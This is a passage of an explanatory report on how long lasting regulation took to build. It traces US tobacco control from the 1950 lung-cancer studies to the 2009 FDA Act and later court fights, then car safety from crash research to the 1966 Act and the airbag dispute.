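# How long lasting regulation took to build: tobacco, car safety, acid rain, finance and data protection

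## What is being timed when people ask how long a regulatory regime took?

Political scientists use the term "regulatory regime" for the laws a government uses to control a hazard, such as cigarette smoke, unsafe cars or polluted air, together with the agencies, courts and budgets that give those laws force. Regimes tend to grow piecemeal, through scientific warnings, campaigns, partial laws, lawsuits and further laws, so how long one took to build depends on which events mark its start and end.

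Tobacco control in the United States can be said to have taken anywhere from 4 to 59 years, depending on which events mark the start and end. Four health organisations wrote to President Kennedy in 1961 asking him to act on smoking. Congress required a warning on every cigarette pack in 1965, 4 years after the request, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over the products themselves in 2009, 48 years after it. Counting to 2009 from 1950, when large British and American studies tied smoking to lung cancer, gives 59 years. Krisberg (2009), in *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health*, placed the 2009 Act almost five decades after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking and more than ten years after Congress first tried to give the FDA this authority. All of these figures are defensible, but they measure different intervals, so comparing tobacco with another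 field means little unless the start and end points are of the same kind.

### Regime, binding rule, durability

Scholars use the word "regime" broadly. *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) treats the regime for a given risk as a set of "director", "detector" and "effector" activities, which means setting a standard, finding out what people do, and changing what they do. Colin Scott's *Regulating Everything* adopts that scheme and counts everyone whose actions shape behaviour in the field as part of the regime, so the regime for smoking in public places includes social disapproval as well as the law. Scott defines regimes this broadly because he thinks people overrate regulatory agencies, which often share with ministries, legislatures and courts the powers to make rules, monitor firms and punish them.

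This breadth makes it hard to measure how long a regime took, since nobody can name the year in which social disapproval began. A narrower definition works better, in which a regulatory regime is a body of binding rules together with the agency, courts and budget that enforce them. It still includes standards, monitoring and correction, but only in forms that can be dated. It also keeps the distinction between regulation on the books and regulation in practice, which gave Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's study of nine British regimes its special interest, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019).

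By this standard, the cigarette label law of 1965 created a rule but very little of a regime. *What the Law Does*, from the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm, ACS CAN, notes that before 2009 no federal agency could require even basic disclosure of what tobacco products contained. The 2009 Act added the missing parts. The FDA's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* overview explains that under the Act tobacco companies must register every year and open their factories to inspection every two years, the agency can set product standards, and a fee on manufacturers pays for the work.

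A binding rule is a requirement that private firms must obey under threat of legal penalty. This excludes official guidance, because a true policy statement establishes no binding norm under the case law covered in Jeffrey Lubbers's guide to US rulemaking. It also excludes voluntary pledges, which a firm can withdraw at will. The definition requires only the threat of a penalty because actual penalties are uncommon even in mature regimes. Scott cites research from a wide range of countries in which agencies used formal sanctions sparingly and preferred to educate and advise all but the most blatant offenders.

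The third condition is durability. A law is durable if its core duties survived a change of government and a serious attempt to repeal, weaken or overturn them. Enactment is not enough, because binding rules can be struck down. The FDA issued tobacco regulations in 1996, but the companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the agency authority to issue them. Stopping the count in 1996 would give 35 years for a regime that was gone four years later. Tobacco companies also quickly challenged the constitutionality of the 2009 Act, but a federal appeals court upheld its core in 2012, as Judge Don Willett recounts in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The Act has since outlasted three changes of president.

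Historians can apply the durability test only in hindsight, so a recent law cannot pass it, however strong the law looks. They must also judge whether a law's "core" has survived when it keeps most of its duties but loses one.

### The four dates

With those definitions in place, four dates describe the path of a regime.

| Date | What happened in that year | Evidence that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
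| Warning date | Evidence of the harm first became widely known among experts | Major studies in leading journals; statements by scientific or health bodies |
| Advocacy date | The first sustained, organised demand for public rules began | Letters, petitions, testimony, founding papers of campaign groups |
| First-rule date | A government at any level enacted the first binding rule on the harm | The statute book |
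| Durable-law date | A legislature enacted the law that later proved durable | The statute book, plus the later history of repeal attempts and court challenges |

It is easier to agree on the year a law was enacted than on the date of a warning. For tobacco, one could choose the studies of 1950 or 12 June 1957. On that day, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, Surgeon General Leroy Burney made it the official position of the US Public Health Service that the evidence pointed to a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Burney restated the position in a medical journal in 1959, but his successor, Luther Terry (1983), remembered that the subject still received little scientific or public attention. The definition refers to experts because the public learns later. The National Library of Medicine reports that only 44 per cent of Americans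 in a 1958 Gallup survey believed smoking caused cancer, compared with 78 per cent by 1968.

The advocacy date depends even more on judgment. Reformers and hygienists campaigned against smoking in the early twentieth century, but those campaigns don't count here because all four dates must concern the same harm, and the campaigners complained of general malaise and declining efficiency. The letter of 1 June 1961 fits better. Terry recounts that the presidents of four national associations, concerned with cancer, heart disease, tuberculosis and public health, sent it jointly. But they asked for a commission to study the problem, and they wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry". That makes 1961 an early choice, since counting from an explicit demand for binding rules would give a later start and a shorter wait.

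The years between a warning and a law are a form of regulatory lag, a term that needs separating from regulatory delay. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes on how fast Western legislatures respond to technical change, defines lag as the gap between a technology becoming feasible and the arrival of rules that react to it. Regulatory delay runs the other way: the technology is ready, and its makers wait for permission, as a drug company waits for approval of a new medicine. (Many writers also say "delay" when they mean slow work by an agency, which is a different complaint.)

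The notes put the lag for computer hacking at about 30 years and for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, at more than 5. Both figures are rough and depend on the starting point. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 but grew dramatically only from 2005, so a count from 1998 would already have reached 15 years when the notes were written. The first telephone hackers appeared in the mid-1960s and the first federal statutes on hacking came about 20 years later, in the mid-1980s. The estimate of 30 years presumably includes the period of light and sporadic prosecution that followed. Counting from the warning date avoids part of this difficulty. Cigarettes and cars were in mass use long before experts had strong evidence against them, so a count from their invention would mostly measure how long the science took.

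### From signature to enforcement

A statute seldom changes what firms do on the day a president signs it. Some duties apply without further steps. For example, the 2009 tobacco Act barred manufacturers from using the words "light", "low" and "mild" starting in July 2010, according to a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project. Many other duties have to wait for rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed requirements.

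GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, divides rulemaking into three phases. Agency staff first gather information and get their managers' approval to proceed. They then draft a proposed rule, with the economic and legal analyses that statutes require, and publish it for comment. Finally, they review the comments, revise the text and publish the final rule. For significant rules from most agencies, a White House office reviews both the proposed and final versions before they are published. Each review generally takes up to 90 days, and Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) adds that the office can extend it once, by 30 days. The law sets no minimum period for public comment, but a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days.

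Estimates of the total disagree for much the same reason that the tobacco figures do. GAO followed 16 rules at four agencies and found an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen, but warned that the sample was not representative. The consumer group Public Citizen looked only at rules with large economic effects, counted from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda, and arrived at about 2.5 years, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from the initial notice and gives a median of 401 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) gives an average of one to two years. Public Citizen favours stronger regulation and Cato, a libertarian institute, favours less, so each had a reason to stress its own number, but the choice of rules and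 starting point could account for much of the gap. Officials interviewed by GAO agreed that a rulemaking ends when the final rule is published, but its beginning was hard to pin down because staff had sometimes worked on the issue for years before the official start.

Some rules also take much longer than averages suggest. Major rules at the federal workplace safety agency took 12.5 years on average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, and the agency's silica dust rule took more than 19.

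Congress can write a deadline into the statute, but the Congressional Research Service cites several studies in which agencies missed such deadlines much more often than they met them. On average, a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months. A few statutes go further, such as a 1990 food-labelling law under which the agency's proposed rules would become binding automatically if it failed to finish within 24 months. People harmed by a late rule can also sue, and a court may then order the agency to act, though it may not dictate the rule's contents.

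A final rule generally cannot take effect until 30 days after it is published, as the Office of the Federal Register explains, or 60 days if it has large economic effects, according to GAO (2026). Firms may get many more months to comply. Meanwhile, opponents can challenge the rule in court, and the agency can decide not to enforce it even when it is formally in effect.

Cigarette warnings have gone through all of these stages. Under the 2009 Act, the FDA had to require colour pictures of the effects of smoking, which together with new text would fill the top half of each pack's front and back. In its fact sheet, the government promised stronger labels by July 2011. According to Willett, the FDA issued a rule in June 2011, but an appeals court struck it down on free-speech grounds before it took effect. The agency did not propose a replacement until August 2019, and it published the final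 version in March 2020. Manufacturers sued again. A Texas district court blocked the rule in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in 2024. The FDA then announced that it would generally not enforce the rule until December 2025. The legal news site JD Supra described the rule as in effect but not enforced.

The FDA's rule requiring picture warnings did not stay in effect. A Texas court postponed its effective date, and in 2025 a Georgia court struck it down because of a defect in the comment procedure. On 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit affirmed the postponement because Congress had listed nine warnings and the rule required eleven. Seventeen years after the law was signed, no manufacturer has to print the pictures.

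Few duties run into this much trouble, but for any duty that needs a rulemaking, counting only to the date of signature understates the wait, usually by a year or more. Enactment is still the better date for comparing fields, because each statute has only one. Its duties each have their own enforcement date, and a historian could make the same law look fast or slow by choosing among them.

### What moves the dates, and which fields to compare

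A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that draws public attention to a problem. One example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices dropped violently. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading in individual large stocks after a 10 per cent move within five minutes. The rules began as a six-month pilot.

Preemption occurs when the law of a higher level of government displaces state or local law. The federal cigarette label law had a preemption clause that barred states from requiring any other health statement on the pack. An early, weak rule can therefore block stronger ones while it remains in force.

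Tobacco, car safety, acid rain, finance and data protection are similar enough to compare. In each field, an organised industry opposed regulation, and the two sides disputed technical evidence about what caused lung cancer, what killed people in crashes, what acidified lakes, what made banks fail, or what harm came from collecting personal data. Advocates in all five fields eventually won at least some binding rules. This biases the sample, because it excludes campaigns that failed and campaigns that have not yet won a first law.

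## How long did tobacco control take?

Congress put a warning on cigarette packs in 1965 and ended cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971. No federal agency had secure authority to regulate the cigarettes themselves until 2009. Most of the wait came after the first laws, when few independent scientists still doubted that smoking killed.

### The studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Doll and Hill (1950) set out to explain the increase in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*. Some doctors thought it only reflected better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, road tar or tobacco.

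Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer in twenty London hospitals. For each, they also questioned a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. Among the men, 2 of the 649 lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 controls. Among the male smokers, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of those without it.

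The odds that a man smoked were 647 to 2 in the cancer group and 622 to 27 in the control group, a ratio of about 14. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* says the study would have reported this as the relative risk if statisticians had then had the method. Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham had published an American study of similar size four months earlier. Of their 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 per cent were non-smokers, compared with an age-adjusted 14.6 per cent of other male hospital patients. Thun puts the relative risk in that study at nearly 7, which is still too high to dismiss as bias.

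Doll and Hill themselves tested whether the interviewers' expectations had biased the answers. Some patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Bias would have made these patients look like heavy smokers, but their smoking histories matched those of people without the disease. One anomaly was that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, later emphasised this result.

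Doctors resisted the findings, largely because most of them smoked, according to Thun. Doll remembered that cancer researchers were very reluctant to accept the conclusion. Larger studies that followed healthy people over time soon confirmed the findings. The warning date is 1950 because strong evidence reached experts that year through two leading medical journals, although many of them rejected it at first. Counting from the Surgeon General's endorsement in 1957 would shorten every later total by seven years.

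### From a letter to a label

Four health organisations wrote to President Kennedy in June 1961 asking for a commission, but they did not get one that year. According to the National Library of Medicine, the administration acted in 1962 after a critical report from the Royal College of Physicians in London. Terry met the organisations' representatives in January 1962 and announced an expert committee in June. Guthrie (1990), in an oral history of the warning-label legislation, also credited the health charities with the initial push.

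Terry let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, nominate members alongside the health groups, and he accepted only candidates who had taken no public position on tobacco. This made their report harder to attack. The ten members reviewed more than 7,000 articles over fourteen months and published the report on 11 January 1964. They found that smokers had a death rate 70 per cent higher than non-smokers. Average smokers were nine to ten times as likely to get lung cancer as non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times as likely.

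The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but proposed none. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first. In June 1964 it issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases. The commission postponed the rule at the request of Congress, and Congress then overrode the rule.

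The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required one sentence on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." Violators faced a fine of up to $10,000. Advertisements needed no warning. The Act also protected the industry from stricter regulators for several years, because it stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969 and prevented states from adding their own health statements. Manufacturers later used the label as a defence in court, arguing that smokers had known the risk.

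The first rule still dates from the Act, because the FTC's rule never took effect. About fifteen states banned cigarette sales at some point between the 1890s and the 1920s, but those laws predate the evidence on lung cancer and had other aims.

Advertising came next. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, ordered stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free time to messages against smoking. Congress then banned the commercials, in a statute that President Nixon signed in April 1970 and that made broadcast cigarette advertising unlawful after 1 January 1971. The National Library of Medicine instead dates the ban to September 1970. The statute also strengthened the pack warning and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to carry most of the free messages against smoking,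 so both the industry and its opponents lost their best advertising medium.

### Why product regulation waited until 2009

Neither statute touched the contents of a cigarette. Manufacturers could change the nicotine level, the additives or the design without telling anyone.

The industry had started contesting the science a decade before the first label. In December 1953 the heads of the main companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing that the evidence was conclusive and promising to fund research. The research body they created funded much work on other possible causes of disease, so company spokesmen could point to open questions and ask lawmakers to wait for more study. At the congressional hearings of 1965 the industry called physicians and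 statisticians who testified that the link remained unproven. The manufacturer Brown & Williamson used the phrase "Doubt is our product" to describe this method in a 1969 memorandum.

The best evidence that this was deliberate came from a lawsuit. In 2006, after a trial that drew on the companies' own files, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major manufacturers had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and an appeals court upheld most of her decision. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals over the wording delayed the first until 2017.

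Doubt about lung cancer explains only part of the delay. By 1968 more than three-quarters of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer, but product regulation was still 41 years away. Doubt about addiction probably mattered more in those later decades. Terry's committee had classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, partly because scientists did not yet fully understand nicotine, and the Surgeon General did not reverse that judgment until 1988. In 1994 the chief executives of seven companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Whether it was addictive mattered legally because the FDA could claim authority over cigarettes only by showing that manufacturers intended nicotine to act as a drug.

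Senior members of Congress from tobacco-growing states also sat on the committees that a tobacco bill had to pass through, and a committee chair can stop a bill by not scheduling it. Jesse Helms of North Carolina chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee from 1981 to 1987. Henry Waxman of California, who ran the 1994 hearing, lost his subcommittee chair when Republicans won the House that November. Thomas Bliley, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris factory, became chair of the full Commerce Committee and showed no interest in further tobacco legislation. Congress had already exempted tobacco from general safety laws, including the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Agencies that regulated toys and industrial chemicals therefore had no power over cigarettes.

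With no new law coming from Congress, the FDA tried to regulate tobacco under existing law. Its 1996 rule treated cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Shops could not sell them to anyone under 18 and had to check young buyers' identification. The rule would also have removed most cigarette vending machines and limited much advertising to black text on a white background.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule in 2000 by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that if the FDA's general drug law covered cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them, because it had itself found them unsafe. She wrote that Congress could not have wanted a ban, because it had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The labelling and advertising laws, which Congress had enacted as modest health measures, thus delayed stronger regulation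 not only through preemption but also by helping to defeat the FDA's rule.

Mississippi sued the manufacturers in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. A national settlement proposed in 1997 would have given the FDA authority over tobacco, but it needed an act of Congress, and in June 1998 its supporters in the Senate fell three votes short of the sixty required to end debate. That November the four largest companies settled directly with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down billboards, stop using cartoon characters and close the Tobacco Institute. Courts can enforce these terms, but the terms are contractual and did not give any agency power over tobacco products.

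Several things had changed by 2009. Philip Morris had supported FDA regulation since about 2001, while its rivals complained that tight marketing limits would lock in its lead. In 2004 Congress ended the quota system that had given tobacco farmers a stake in the companies' political fights. The Senate approved FDA authority that year, but House negotiators removed it from the final bill. After the 2008 election, Waxman took over the House committee responsible for the bill, a supportive president took office, and the Senate passed it by 79 votes to 17. Philip Morris was the largest company the statute would regulate, and its support makes it hard to say how much of the 48-year wait advocates could have avoided by pressing harder.

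### Cities and states went ahead

The federal statutes preempted state rules on labels and, later, advertising, but not rules about where people could smoke. Advocates pursued these rules from the 1970s. Arizona restricted smoking in a number of public places in 1973, and Minnesota required no-smoking areas in most public buildings in 1975. These laws bound employers, restaurants and building owners, not manufacturers.

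California shows why advocates went to city councils. Statewide ballot measures to restrict smoking failed in 1978 and 1980 after the industry heavily outspent their supporters. Berkeley had already limited smoking in restaurants in 1977, and San Francisco passed a workplace ordinance in 1983. Tobacco companies forced a referendum on the San Francisco law and narrowly lost. Dozens of other communities followed, and in 1994 the state adopted a smoke-free workplace law that covered bars from 1998. In 1994, voters also rejected, by more than two to one, a Philip Morris measure that would have replaced local ordinances with a weaker statewide standard.

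Local campaigns worked partly because tobacco companies could cultivate a few committee chairs in Washington but not the members of hundreds of local councils, who met their constituents every week. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could not win at the local level and so made its priority state preemption, which stops cities from setting stricter rules than the state. More than a dozen states passed preemption laws.

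Congress acted on smoke-free air once a proposal could bypass the committees. In 1987 Richard Durbin of Illinois offered a House floor amendment to a spending bill to ban smoking on short domestic flights, and it passed by five votes. Congress extended the ban to nearly all domestic flights two years later.

Even so, smoking restrictions spread slowly. In 2002, Delaware became the first state to ban smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars. By the end of 2010, about 35 years after Minnesota passed its law, 25 states and the District of Columbia had such bans. Local rules gave millions of people protection that Congress would not provide, but they did not cover people in states without them and could not regulate what went into cigarettes.

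### An international treaty in eight years

The World Health Organization (WHO) moved faster. It adopted a tobacco treaty eight years after its first resolution on one, and the treaty took effect two years later. Member states asked for a study of a possible treaty in 1995 and in 1996 asked the organisation to start developing one. They adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005, after forty countries had ratified it.

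Parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control must require health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main faces of a pack within three years of joining. They have five years to ban tobacco advertising, or to restrict it where their constitutions do not allow a ban. They must also protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places. The convention has more than 180 parties. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it.

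The two counts measure different things, so the treaty does not show that tobacco regulation could have taken eight years. The negotiators began 45 years after the studies of 1950 and could copy rules that several countries had already tried. A treaty also binds governments rather than firms. A cigarette maker faces a penalty only after a national legislature passes a law, and the convention lets each country do that at its own pace.

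### Has the 2009 Act lasted?

The core of the 2009 Act survived the manufacturers' constitutional challenge and is still in force. The Act has a weaker record where the agency had to write further rules or decide how strictly to enforce existing ones.

The picture warnings are the clearest failure. Willett's account of the repeated defeats shows how each court decision shaped the next attempt. An appeals court struck down the 2011 version because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. For the 2020 version, the agency dropped that aim and claimed only that the warnings would improve public understanding. It also replaced seven of the nine warnings that Congress had written and added two more. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit rejected the free-speech challenge because it found the warnings factual and uncontroversial, but a court then blocked the rule because of the extra warnings.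 The FDA's appeal against a separate ruling in Georgia was pending in August 2026. Packs still carry text warnings from 1984.

The effort to ban menthol followed a similar course but did not reach court. The Act banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but left the FDA to consider menthol, the flavour in about a third of cigarettes sold. An advisory committee told the agency in 2011 that removing menthol would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, the Biden White House put off a decision in 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. By then, Massachusetts and California had banned menthol cigarettes.

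In April 2025 the government removed the head of the FDA's tobacco centre, cut staff there and closed most of the smoking office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One round of the wider layoffs cut about 4,000 people, a fifth of the FDA's workforce, according to SAN's *FDA commissioner resigns before Trump could fire him*. Manufacturers' fees pay for the tobacco centre, so cutting its staff weakened enforcement without saving taxpayers much.

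The most serious test of the Act came over e-cigarettes. The Act requires a new tobacco product to obtain FDA authorisation before sale, and the agency extended that requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016. CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions* reported that the commissioner left in May 2026 because the administration had forced him to approve fruit-flavoured products. The same month, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed enforcement against some unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026), in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, reported that officials thought the guidance could bring hundreds more such products to market. Seven health organisations, a paediatrician and a parent sued in July. They argued in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA Over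 Policy* (2026) that the agency cannot waive a statutory requirement. They filed in the court that had struck down a similar FDA policy from 2017.

Courts ruled both for and against the FDA during 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit upheld the agency's detailed rule on applications and held that the Act itself imposes the rule's key requirements (Tobacco Reporter, *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule*, 2026). In April a Washington judge removed premium cigars from the FDA's 2016 rule (Tobacco Reporter, *Judge Issues Final Ruling on Decade-Long ‘Premium Cigar’ Definition*, 2026). In June the Fifth Circuit threw out a fine that the FDA had imposed on a shop for selling unauthorised products. Dickos (2026), in *Barn-Burned*, called the decision the most severe blow yet to the agency's power to impose such penalties. In August the same court ruled that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured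 e-cigarettes amounted to a rule made without public comment (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). One vape company reported in November that the agency had withdrawn refusals covering 280 of its products, though the products still lack permission for sale (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products*, 2026).

The FDA announced in September 2026 that it was considering changes to its authorisation process, which subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds wanted a court to overturn. It was also still writing new rules under the Act. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Proposes Rule to Detain Potentially Violative Tobacco Products* (2026) describes procedures the agency proposed in December for holding suspect tobacco products for up to 30 days. By then the agency had its third leader of the year, according to AP's *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner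 named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

For cigarettes, whose regulation is timed here, the Act meets the test of durability because no Congress has repealed its core duties and no court has struck them down. The statute still requires authorisation for e-cigarettes, but this requirement binds sellers less than it did a year earlier.

### The four dates

This report dates lasting tobacco regulation to the 2009 Act because, unlike the statutes of 1965 and 1970, it gave an agency authority over tobacco products. For advertising alone, the date could be 1970, nine years after the letter to Kennedy, since the broadcast ban survived a constitutional challenge in 1972 and every later change of government. The 1965 label requirement has also lasted, though the industry had little reason to attack a law that protected it.

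| Date | Year | Event | Years since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 1950 | Wynder and Graham, and Doll and Hill, link smoking to lung cancer | – |
| Advocacy date | 1961 | Four health organisations write to President Kennedy | 11 |
| First-rule date | 1965 | Congress requires a warning on cigarette packs | 4 |
| Durable-law date | 2009 | Congress gives the FDA authority over tobacco products | 44 |

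The durable law came 48 years after the advocacy date and 59 years after the warning date.

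## How long did car safety regulation take?

In September 1966, ten months after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Congress passed the law that still governs car safety. The research behind the law was already 24 years old. A requirement under the law that cars automatically protect people in the front seats took another three decades to reach every new vehicle.

### From careful drivers to survivable crashes

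For decades, American traffic safety campaigns focused on roads and drivers. In *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Weingroff (2021) recounts that carmakers supported better roads and driver training while making their cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Blaming crashes on careless driving implied that the design of the car had little to do with safety.

Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived an air crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, wanted to know why some people survive impacts that kill others. He collected newspaper reports of people who had survived falls from great heights. In 1942 he analysed eight such falls in the journal *War Medicine*, estimating the force of each and comparing it with the injuries.

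Doubling the distance over which a body stops from a given speed halves the average force on it. At 30 miles an hour, a passenger's head that hits a steel dashboard and stops within an inch decelerates at an average of about 360 times gravity. If padding or a panel that bends extends the stopping distance to a foot, the average drops to about 30 times gravity. DeHaven concluded that people can survive very large forces if they are spread over enough time and enough of the body.

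Engineers could therefore save lives without preventing crashes or requiring drivers to behave better. They could pad dashboards, fit seat belts and collapsible steering columns, and strengthen door locks so that people stayed inside the car.

DeHaven's work led to a crash-injury project at Cornell University in 1942, but for its first decade the project mainly studied aircraft. A sister project on cars began in 1953. The year 1942 is an early choice for the warning date because few road traffic experts knew about the research at first. Counting from 1953 would take 11 years off the total.

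### Ten years of advocacy

Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama opened House hearings on traffic safety in 1956 and then spent years pressing for legislation. That same year, Ford advertised a set of safety features called "Lifeguard Design". According to Weingroff, the model did not sell, and carmakers dropped safety from their advertising. The industry took this as proof that buyers would not pay for safety. Advocates could instead conclude that nothing would change without regulation.

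In April 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, wrote in *The Reporter* that engineers already knew how to make vehicles safer. The same month, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, wrote in *The Nation* that Detroit designed cars for style, cost, performance and planned obsolescence rather than safety. Moynihan joined the Labor Department under President Kennedy, and in 1964 he hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day.

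Wisconsin set the first binding rule in 1961, when it required front seat belts in new cars from the 1962 model year, and other states copied it. Some states had required safety glass since the 1930s, but those laws predate DeHaven's research. Congress set narrow standards for brake fluid in 1962 and for seat belts sold across state lines in 1963.

Roberts's main victory was a 1964 law that required cars bought by the federal government to meet safety standards. The General Services Administration, which buys the cars, published 17 standards the next year. They applied only to government purchases, so a manufacturer that ignored them would lose a large customer but face no penalty. The standards also gave later lawmakers tested wording to work from.

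### The Act of 1966

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut began hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book appeared. His subcommittee held 11 hearings over the following year and heard 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). The book blamed manufacturers for selling unsafe vehicles and singled out General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair, which Nader said tended to go out of control and roll over. Nader told the subcommittee in February 1966 that a car should protect even a careless driver, since no campaign could make people drive perfectly.

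General Motors had meanwhile retained an attorney, who hired private detectives to look for damaging facts about Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about his politics and private life. The day after Nader testified, a police lieutenant turned two men away from a Senate building where they had been asking for him. On hearing of it, Ribicoff's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

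General Motors admitted the investigation on 9 March. Its president, James Roche, apologised before the subcommittee in a nationally televised hearing on 22 March. The book, which had sold steadily until then, became a bestseller.

President Johnson had sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before the company's admission, so the scandal did not produce the bill. The University of Delaware's history of the Act describes a six-year, $700 million programme, with administration bills introduced in both chambers that day. The scandal probably made the final text stronger. Committees in both chambers toughened Johnson's proposals, and the final negotiated version mostly followed the stricter House bill. The trade paper *Automotive News* wrote that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

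The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 in June, and the House passed its own by 317 to 0 in August. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. The act gave a new federal agency, soon to become the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), power to set safety standards for every new vehicle. It also required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects and barred states from setting different standards where a federal standard applied.

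Congress could move this quickly because others had already done much of the work. The Cornell researchers had studied how people were injured, and the government's purchasing standards showed what a rule might contain. Johnson chose William Haddon, a physician whose career had focused on traffic injuries, to run the new agency. Congress told the agency to base its first standards on existing ones and to issue them by 31 January 1967. These first standards applied from the 1968 models.

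### Thirty years of automatic crash protection

The next rules were harder because the agency wanted technology that carmakers did not already use. Few Americans wore seat belts in the 1960s. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require "passive restraints", devices such as airbags or automatic belts that protect people without any action on their part. The requirement became part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208.

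In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted the idea of requiring airbags and automatic belts but blocked the requirements because the crash-test method was not objective enough. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 legal history of NHTSA, the ruling left in place another option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. NHTSA had never wanted the interlock, but Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had promoted it, and the agency added it to its proposal in 1971 after Ford officials met President Nixon.

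Carmakers fitted interlocks to 1974 models, and drivers bombarded Congress with complaints. Supporters estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress barred any standard requiring interlocks or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same amendments gave Congress a veto over future passive-restraint standards, but the Supreme Court later held this kind of veto unconstitutional.

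Each new administration then changed course. President Ford's transportation secretary suspended the passive-restraint requirement in 1976. President Carter's secretary reinstated it in 1977, for model years 1982 to 1984. Some opponents challenged that version in court as too strict and others as too weak, but the appeals court upheld it in *Pacific Legal Foundation*. President Reagan took office in 1981 promising relief for the car industry. That October NHTSA rescinded the requirement, ten months before it would have taken effect, according to the appeals court's 1982 decision against the agency.

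NHTSA justified its decision by arguing that the rule would save few lives. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent. Owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them detached.

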